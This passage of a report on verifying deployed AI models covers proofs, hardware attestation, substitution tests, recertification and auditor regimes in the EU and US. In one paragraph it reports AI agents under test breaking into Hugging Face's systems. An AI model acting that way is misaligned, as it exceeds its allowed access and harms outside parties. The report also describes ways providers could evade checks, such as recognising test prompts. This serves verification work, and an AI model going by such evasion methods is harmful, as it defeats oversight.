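| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 s | 183 kB | 2.4 s | A whole inference |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | 19 s | Every token of the reply, and where it stops |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | About 9 s per 1,024-token request | 18.8 MB | 17 s | One token, by default |
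| Sampled path | Llama-2-7B | About 6 ms | 3.4 MB | 12 ms | The values on one path |

Compressing a model doesn't reduce proving time much. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), proving a run of the smallest version of GPT-2 on a 16-token text took 104 seconds, and the length of the text affected the time far more than the precision of the weights did.

A provider can also mislead users without swapping the weights. Language models usually pick each token at random from the likely ones. A provider that controls the random numbers could generate 50 replies and send the one it likes best, and each would be a genuine output of the certified model. Sable prevents this by deriving the random numbers from a number the user supplies. FlashProve doesn't check the random choice of tokens, and Solberg notes that it would accept a truncated reply.

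### Proving only some of the answers

Proving an answer with FlashProve takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, so few services could afford to prove every answer. South and colleagues propose that the provider instead produce a proof only when a user challenges an answer. The provider would sign each answer it sends, so that it couldn't later deny having given it.

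Suppose a provider secretly sends 10% of a hospital's queries to a cheaper model, and the hospital challenges 30 of its 3,000 answers at random. The chance that at least one challenged answer came from the cheaper model is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%. Proving 1% of the answers at 72 times the normal GPU time would add 72% to the provider's total GPU time, far less than proving them all. The hospital only finds out afterwards, so the challenges deter cheating but don't protect a patient whose answer came from the cheaper model.

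### Attested answers and a public registry

Reuel and colleagues describe a two-stage scheme that could link every answer to an audit, using trusted execution environments (TEEs):

1. The company loads the whole pipeline into a group of TEEs. This includes the steps that prepare the input and process the output, as well as the model.
2. The auditor tests the pipeline, then asks the TEEs for a certificate that identifies it. The certificate goes into a public registry.
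3. A user who sends a question to the pipeline can request a certificate with the answer.
4. The user's software compares this certificate with the one in the registry. If the company has changed anything in the pipeline, they don't match.

Reuel and colleagues want the last step to work like a web browser, which checks each site's certificate in the background and warns the user only if something is wrong. The hospital's software would also have to check that the certifier hasn't withdrawn the entry, and that the signed record contains hashes of this question and this answer. Without the hash check, the company could attach a genuine certificate from one query to a cheaper model's answer to another.

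As in the PAL*M tests, the overhead depends mostly on how often the hardware has to hash the weights. A service that hashed them once and kept them in protected memory could spread the hashing time over thousands of answers.

Reuel and colleagues expect the scheme to suit only a few critical systems because of the overhead that running everything inside TEEs still adds. They also worry that pipelines change more often than auditors can test them, and that an auditor might try to steal the weights. It is also unclear what a registry of model versions should record, or how anyone would verify the entries.

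*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the AI risk research institute MIRI, suggests a much stricter registry for agreements between governments. Developers would file a commitment to every saved version of a model, and to the software around it, with an independent body. They could deploy only approved systems, even inside their own companies.

AFTUNE's spot checks of training also work for single answers. The model runs on ordinary GPUs, and a TEE recomputes only a group of layers that the user picks, which reduces the amount of trusted hardware needed. Checking any group would reveal that the provider had swapped the whole model, but if the provider had altered only one group out of eight, a single random check would have a one-in-eight chance of finding the change.

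The weak point is still the allowance for rounding differences, which an attacker can exploit in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format. Jin and colleagues found that a 32-bit format made the differences 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, but it doubles the memory the weights need.

### Comparing answers with the reference model

If the provider offers neither proofs nor attestations, the user can still look for signs of a swap. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists four kinds of substitute: a smaller model from the same family, a compressed copy, a fine-tuned version and an unrelated model.

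In the basic test, the user sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model. Suppose the trusted copy answers "yes" to a certain prompt 70% of the time, and the service answers "yes" in 55 out of 100 tries. If the service were running the same model, chance would produce a gap that large about once in 1,000 tests. But if the provider sends only a tenth of its queries to a substitute model, the expected gap shrinks from 15 points to 1.5, and the user needs about 10,000 tries for the same confidence.

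Honest services also differ from one another because they use different software and settings. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses both problems with a test that looks for individual replies the advertised model would be unlikely to write at any temperature (the setting that controls how random the model's output is). Across 26 honest services, the test's false alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When a provider diverted 10% of queries to another model, the test had at least a 69% chance of detecting it in 13 of 16 experimental conditions.

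Those rates are good enough for choosing which services to inspect, but too weak to show that a particular service diverts queries. If 50 of 1,000 services diverted queries, a test with a 69% detection rate and a 6.9% false alarm rate would flag about 35 of them, along with about 66 honest services. Repeating the test would help only if the false alarms came from chance rather than from an unusual but honest set-up.

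A provider that recognises test prompts can send them to the certified model and use a different model for other prompts. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) warns that tests based only on outputs or writing style are often not robust against realistic substitution.

The sepsis model is easier to test because it always gives the same score for the same blood results. At the audit, the company could prove what scores the certified model gives a few hundred invented patients. The regulator could then give those patients and their scores to hospitals, which would mix the patients in with real queries. The patients can be invented because the hospital is checking which model answered, not whether the answer is right. Each should be used only once, or the company could learn to recognise it.

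### When does a certificate lapse?

Changing a single weight changes the hash, so the new model no longer matches the certificate. That doesn't make all the old evidence worthless.

| Change | Old evidence that still helps | New evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on another hospital's patients | Where the original model's data came from | Accuracy, and whether the model reveals the new patients' records |
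| Compression | Where the data came from; a differential privacy guarantee, if the compression didn't use the training records | Accuracy, overall and for each group |
| New alarm setting, system prompt or filter | Claims about the weights, such as their training data | Behaviour of the whole system |
| Yearly retraining on new hospital data | Evidence about the procedure, if it stays the same | Everything about the new weights |

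The third row is the easiest to overlook. A system prompt is standing instructions that a provider adds to each user's question, and a filter blocks certain questions or answers. A provider can rewrite the system prompt or remove a filter without changing the weights. According to Reuel and colleagues, how a regulator could make sure that required filters stay attached is an open problem.

The deployed model can also differ from the certified one from the first day. For example, the zkLLMPoT proof by Liang and colleagues covers a copy with rounded weights, while the company may deploy the original. If the alarm is set at 0.3, the copy might compute a patient's risk as 0.2998 and not raise the alarm, while the original computes 0.3001 and raises it.

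The company can measure how much this matters by running both copies on the same patients with sepsis. If the copies disagree on 0.5% of these patients, their sensitivities can differ by at most 0.5 percentage points. Testing on all patients could understate the disagreement. If 5% of all patients have sepsis, a disagreement rate of 0.1% overall could mean 2% among those with sepsis.

FlashProve-Next addresses the harder problem of proving what the service actually runs. The provider commits to the deployed weights, their number format and any hidden prompt, then proves that randomly chosen parts of the calculation are correct to within normal rounding error. The default is 105 random checks in each of three categories. If half of the work in one category is false, the chance of passing all its checks is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. A provider that secretly retries 2⁶⁴ times still has only about a 2⁻⁴¹ chance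 of passing.

However, the guarantee applies only when at least half of the tokens in a reply have been replaced, and Song acknowledges that a provider could replace just under half in every reply and still pass. Lowering the limit to a tenth would make the proofs take about 6.6 times as much computation. Even with only 153 checks in total, proving a reply took 450 seconds for a model with 600 million parameters.

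### Renewing a certificate after a change

Full recertification is the safest response to a change in the model. But an audit needs 3,745 fresh cases, which the five hospitals would take almost two years to supply, too long if the model is retrained every year. With the normal approximation, the audit would need 610 cases, which they could supply in under four months. The hospitals would have to keep those cases out of the new training data.

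A less demanding option is to prove that the new model is not much worse than the old one. Liang and colleagues' proof can compare two committed models on cases that the auditor chooses. Suppose that among 1,000 new sepsis patients, the new model catches 25 that the old one missed and misses 15 that the old one caught, which puts it ahead by 1 percentage point. Only the 40 patients on whom the models disagree add uncertainty, so the regulator can be 95% confident that the new model is at most about 0.04 percentage points worse. If the regulator had tested each model on a different 1,000 patients, it could not have ruled out that the new model was almost a full point worse.

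If the regulator compares each year's model with the previous year's and accepts a drop of half a point, the model could be 2.5 points worse after five years without ever failing. Comparing each version with the one that passed the full audit is better. Limiting how far the weights may move would be a poor substitute for testing the model's answers, since even a small change to the weights can plant a backdoor.

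The regulator can also approve changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows this for medical devices through predetermined change control plans, and finalised its guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. The manufacturer submits the plan with its application to market the device. The plan describes the intended changes and how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

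For the sepsis model, a plan might allow the company to retrain once a year on new records from the same five hospitals, and to release the result if it catches at least 90% of cases in a fresh sample. Extending the model to newborns would be outside the plan and need a new application. The plan should also limit the number of attempts each year, so that a bad model is less likely to pass by luck.

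| Route | What the regulator does after each change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full recertification | Runs a new audit | Uses the most fresh cases |
| Proof of a bounded change | Picks cases and checks a comparison with the certified model | Small losses can build up |
| Change approved in advance | Confirms that the company followed the plan | The plan may not foresee what goes wrong |

These routes can work together. The plan could require a comparison proof for each release, and the regulator could add the new version's hash to the registry once the proof is verified. The old version's entry also needs an expiry date. Otherwise, a hospital that never installs the update would keep seeing a valid certificate, even if its patients no longer resembled those in the audit.

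## Who may issue a certificate, and who checks the issuer?

An entry in a registry is only as credible as the body that issued the certificate. For the sepsis model, that body could be a government agency, a firm the agency has approved, or a consultancy the company itself chose. Many certificates sold today cover the company rather than its model.

### Certifying an organisation or a model

ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work, including its policies, risk assessments and division of responsibilities. A certification body reads the organisation's documents, interviews staff and checks samples of records. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. ISO writes the standard but issues no certificates. National accreditation bodies check the certification bodies, and a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (2025),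 covers what their auditors need to know.

Such an auditor can establish that the sepsis company has and follows a procedure for checking data quality. The auditor doesn't measure how many sepsis cases the model catches, so two companies can hold the same certificate even if one sells a much worse model.

The French breast implant maker PIP exploited a similar gap. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification firm, approved the implants' design and audited PIP's quality system under EU law. PIP then filled many implants with cheap industrial silicone. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that the law at the time didn't generally require such a firm to make surprise visits or test the implants, although it had to act on signs that they might not meet requirements. A swapped model is easier to detect than swapped silicone if the certificate contains the model's hash, but there is no reason for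 an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to contain one.

One new American scheme assesses both the organisation and its products. The accountants' body AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) present it as the first comprehensive independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines SOC 2, an accountant's examination of a company's controls, with technical tests of AI agents that the assessors repeat every quarter (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Desai welcomes the scheme, but her firm, Schellman, sells AI assurance.

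### The European system

The European Union's AI Act requires each high-risk system to be assessed before it goes on sale. Only some of these systems need an outside assessor, called a notified body.

| System | Who assesses it | When the duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| Medical software that already needs outside review under device law, probably including the sepsis model | A notified body, as part of the device review | 2 August 2028 |
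| Credit scoring, and risk assessment for life and health insurance | The developer | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The developer, if it follows official standards in full; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |

The dates come from the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that postponed the original deadlines of August 2026 and August 2027. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where device law would take over most of these duties.

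A bank's credit model can therefore carry the EU's CE mark without any outsider having examined it. If the bank followed a harmonised standard, authorities would presume that it meets the matching legal duty. Following ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't create that presumption. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their 2025 deadline for the harmonised standards, which was a main reason for the postponement. They released the first draft, on quality management, for comment in October 2025 and aimed to finish the most important standards by the end of 2026.

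The Act's data rules cover much of what a regulator would ask about the sepsis model. Training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The developer must document where the data came from, why any personal data was originally collected, how staff labelled and cleaned the records, and what it did about likely biases.

Notified bodies have strong rights to check these claims. They can have full access to the training and test data, including by remote connection, where their work requires it. If they aren't satisfied with the developer's tests, they have to run their own. They can also demand the trained model and its weights, but only by reasoned request and after all other reasonable means of verification have proved insufficient. If the training data break the rules, the developer has to retrain the model before applying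 again.

In the sepsis case, the company's contract with the hospitals would have to give the notified body access or let it run approved programs at each hospital.

Each member state has an authority that approves and monitors notified bodies, and the Commission can investigate any body whose competence it doubts. A notified body must be independent of the developers it assesses and of their competitors, must not sell consultancy that compromises this independence, and normally needs liability insurance. But the developer still chooses and pays the body.

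General-purpose models, such as large language models, need no certificate. Their developers must keep records for the authorities of how they trained and tested the model, what type of data they used and where it came from, how they selected and cleaned it, and how much computing power they used. They must also publish a summary of the training content. Free open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements unless they pose a systemic risk.

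Those documents are the developer's own account. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had enforceable powers to evaluate a model itself if the documents leave doubts about compliance or it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can request access to the model and its source code, appoint outside experts, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June.

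### American laws and the White House accord

California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. The first, SB 813, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write rules for designating "independent verification organisations", according to the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The statute sets no date for designating the first organisation, although Stan describes the 2028 deadline as one for certifying the verifiers.

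Developers do not have to hire a verifier. An applicant to become one must demonstrate expertise and state which tests and technologies it would use. The agency must set up a procedure for suspending verifiers, taking into account conflicts of interest, misleading reports and lapses in cybersecurity.

The California law defines a "covered AI audit" as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a developer needs to comply with state law. In July, the bill still covered audits of the model itself, according to a State Assembly analysis. The bill therefore shifted from certifying models towards certifying organisations before it became law.

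The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars anyone else from selling or conducting covered audits from then on. The official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists several ways to police them:

- Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct.
- An auditor must not seek a job with a client during the audit, or audit a company in which it has an interest that would impair its independence.
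- An auditor must not punish employees who blow the whistle.
- The agency can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General.

An earlier version barred an auditor from working for a client for 12 months after the audit, but legislators dropped the restriction. Accountants in good standing are exempt from some of the rules, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

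Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both laws and that the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association, opposed them because national and international standards are still developing. In a letter on SB 813, BSA called state rules for verifiers premature but welcomed August amendments that removed a planned safety commission and state-written minimum standards.

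According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, Illinois's SB 315 requires developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, to undergo an independent audit every year. It also includes rules on access and publication. Virginia has ordered a study of how to license auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027. The Transparency Coalition campaigns for such laws and advised on SB 315's wording.

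At the federal level, there is only a voluntary accord on frontier models, which President Trump and the leaders of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, NVIDIA and SpaceX's xAI) signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives their reports. The accord creates no legal duties. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that the text leaves open whether to turn it into law later.

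According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the companies have since agreed to hire their external auditors by 31 December 2026 but have set no date by which the auditors must finish. Desai objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Stricter rules would probably bring work to firms like hers, but her objection is sound, because the accord's public terms contain none of these definitions.

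| Scheme | What the auditor examines | Who has to take part | Who approves the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How the organisation manages AI | Nobody | National accreditation bodies |
| EU notified bodies | The system, its documents and data, and if necessary the weights | Developers of many AI medical devices and some biometric systems | National authorities |
| California's two laws | Internal controls | No developer; auditors must register from 2029 | The Government Operations Agency |
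| White House accord | Whether the developer's controls work | Six companies, by their own promise | Nobody |

None of the American measures would require the sepsis company to hire an auditor unless it also built frontier models. Its main hurdle in the United States would be the FDA's own review of medical devices.

### Who pays the auditor, and who grants access?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the break-in. Stan reports that METR used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free, and that it used a model from the same family as the one involved in the attack.

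Neither fact shows that METR's conclusion was wrong, but an investigator that can't afford such a bill depends on the company under investigation for its tools as well as its evidence. The choice of model is a separate weakness, because a related model might overlook the same things or judge the other model's behaviour too leniently. METR could have tested for this by repeating the analysis with another company's model, if OpenAI's confidentiality rules had allowed it to share the logs.

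California lets a verifier charge the developer market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. This rules out the most obvious bribes, but a verifier may still favour a developer in the hope of repeat business. If a verifier earns £200,000 a year from the sepsis company, failing the model could cost it £1 million over five years, even if every fee is fixed.

AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), calls for stricter rules for evaluators who work inside frontier AI companies. Under these rules, an evaluator would have no other significant business with the company, keep control of what it publishes, and have funding that would continue after an unwelcome finding. It would also have the same access as the company's own highly privileged staff, except to sensitive data that belong to customers and other third parties.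 Several signatories, including a co-founder of AIUC, run organisations that evaluate AI or sell assurance, so they would benefit from more demand for such work.

The exception for third-party data makes sense for a language-model company, but it would exclude the most important evidence in the sepsis case, where all the training records belong to third parties. An evaluator with full access to the company's offices would still have to rely on the hospitals, or on proofs and attestations, for any claim about the data.

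A developer that chooses its auditor can also try several until one passes its model. Suppose each of five auditors has an independent 10% chance of passing a faulty model. A company that approaches them in turn and doesn't disclose the failures has a 41% chance of getting a pass. If somebody else assigns the auditor, the chance stays at 10%. A public register of every audit started, including those that don't lead to a certificate, would also expose the repeated attempts.

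The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards, collect fees from AI companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing a client by failing its model. The scheme's weakness is that it is voluntary, so a company that expects to fail can stay out. It would reach those companies only if buyers or insurers insisted on clearinghouse audits.

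### Private verifiers or public ones?

The original SB 813 went further towards private regulation. It came from Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). Supporters of this approach argue that private verifiers can pay for scarce specialists, compete to develop better tests and update their methods faster than a legislature can change a law. The state would set the goals and drop verifiers that did poor work. An insurer that pays when a certified system fails would have another reason to test it properly.

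Competition among verifiers can also reward leniency, because their customer is the developer rather than the patient. Competition works better if verifiers lose money or their licence when models they passed turn out to be bad, and if someone keeps a record of these failures that others can check.

The Federation of American Scientists accepts private auditors partly because it expects recent Supreme Court decisions to weaken the independence and expertise of federal agencies. It wants Congress to ensure that an agency can still supervise the auditors.

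The British government also favoured a market. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market, worth about £1 billion in 2024, and projected growth to £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removes barriers to adopting AI. Third-party specialists made up only a small part of the market. The department planned an £11 million innovation fund and a consortium to develop a code of ethics and a skills framework for the profession, but the roadmap created no legal duty to undergo an audit. The government's website now labels the roadmap a publication of the 2024 to 2026 Starmer government, so its plans don't bind the present government.

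*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, warns that a badly designed scheme could miss the most serious risks and protect AI companies more than people. It cites a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' practices much. The group's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that assessors still struggle to build tests that measure what they want to measure, and that there is little agreement on the main risks. Accreditation can't settle either problem. It can confirm that an auditor follows an accepted method, but somebody has to develop a good one first. Developing one is easier for a sepsis model, where doctors can later confirm who had sepsis, than for a general-purpose model with thousands of uses.

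### Should a certificate limit liability?

The 2025 wording of SB 813, included in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have required courts to presume that the developer of a certified model took reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. This protection would have given developers a strong incentive to join a voluntary scheme, and a clearer idea in advance of what the law expected of them.

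The presumption would have been particularly hard to overturn if the model had been trained on confidential records. Suppose the sepsis model misses Maria's infection and she sues. To show that the company was careless, she might need the hospitals' diagnoses, the training logs and the weights, none of which she would be allowed to see. The company would only have to produce its certificate. If it had chosen a lenient certifier, she would bear the consequences.

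The signed law drops the presumption. An audit done to a recognised standard is now "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim for harm. A court can therefore ask what the auditor examined, which favours certificates that state their scope and evidence precisely.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier for people injured by a product to prove their claims. It covers software and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. If a claimant has a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the developer refuses. The developer has to disclose only the evidence at its disposal, which in the sepsis case might not include the hospitals' records. A signed record of each training step would help, because the developer could disclose it without holding any patient data.

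A certifier can also be liable for its own mistakes. After the PIP scandal, TÜV Rheinland won a case in Germany's highest civil court, but French appeal judges found it negligent in 2021. Certifiers who face such claims will want good evidence. They may also decline difficult work, or charge more for it than a small medical company can pay.

### Would an authority accept a proof?

Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's SB 813 mentions zero-knowledge proofs or hardware attestation, but both are broad enough to allow them. Under SB 813, an applicant can propose its own technologies and methods. Under the AI Act, a notified body may demand a model's weights only after other reasonable means of verification have proved insufficient. A proof of the model's score could be one of those means, so a developer with valuable weights has a reason to offer one.

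European law already gives some cryptographic evidence legal force. Under the eIDAS Regulation, which covers electronic signatures and similar services, an organisation can put a "qualified" electronic seal on a file. Courts then presume that nobody has altered the file and that it came from that organisation. They make a similar presumption about the date and time given by a qualified timestamp. Providers of these services must pass an audit at least every two years.

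The sepsis consortium could use both services today. Each hospital would seal the hash of its records, and the company would timestamp its commitment to the model before the regulator revealed the test cases. Anyone who disputed the source of the hashes or the order of events would have to prove otherwise. But no comparable presumption covers a zero-knowledge proof that the model catches 90% of cases, so an expert would have to explain the proof to the court.

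Legal duties are also vaguer than the statements that proofs can cover. A proof can't cover "sufficiently representative" until an authority turns it into a calculation, for example by requiring that at least 15% of the training patients were over 75. The table gives such calculations for some of the AI Act's duties.

| Duty under the AI Act | What a proof or attestation could show | What people still have to judge |
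|---|---|---|
| Document the origin of the data | The model came only from records that the five hospitals sealed | Whether the hospitals collected and used them lawfully |
| Use representative data | The share of patients in each age group, without showing the records | Which groups matter, and how many patients are enough |
| Use data as free of errors as possible | An agreed cleaning program ran on every record | Whether the diagnoses are right |
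| State the system's accuracy | The committed model's score on fresh cases | The measure and the pass mark |
| Allow human oversight | Very little | Whether doctors notice and correct the model's mistakes |

Somebody must then check that the proof covers the right statement and that the software is sound. A loophole like the false division that ZKBoost closed could let a bad model pass even if everyone on the auditor's side is honest. The US government's programme for validating encryption products offers a way to organise this work. The manufacturer pays an accredited laboratory to test the product, but a government body reviews the results and issues the certificate. An accredited laboratory could likewise examine each version of proof software and attestation programs once, so that regulators wouldn't need their own cryptographers.

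For hardware evidence, the authority also has to decide in advance how long developers have to replace their attestations after researchers break a chip's security. Otherwise, it might have to choose between withdrawing many useful medical products at once and leaving doubtful certificates in force.

The authority also needs a way to examine the records underlying a proof after something has gone wrong. The AI Act requires developers to keep their technical documentation for ten years, but privacy law may require the hospitals to delete some of the records much sooner. A commitment is no use to an investigator once the file it was made to is gone. The consortium would have to agree in advance which records to keep for an investigation, who may open them and when to destroy them.
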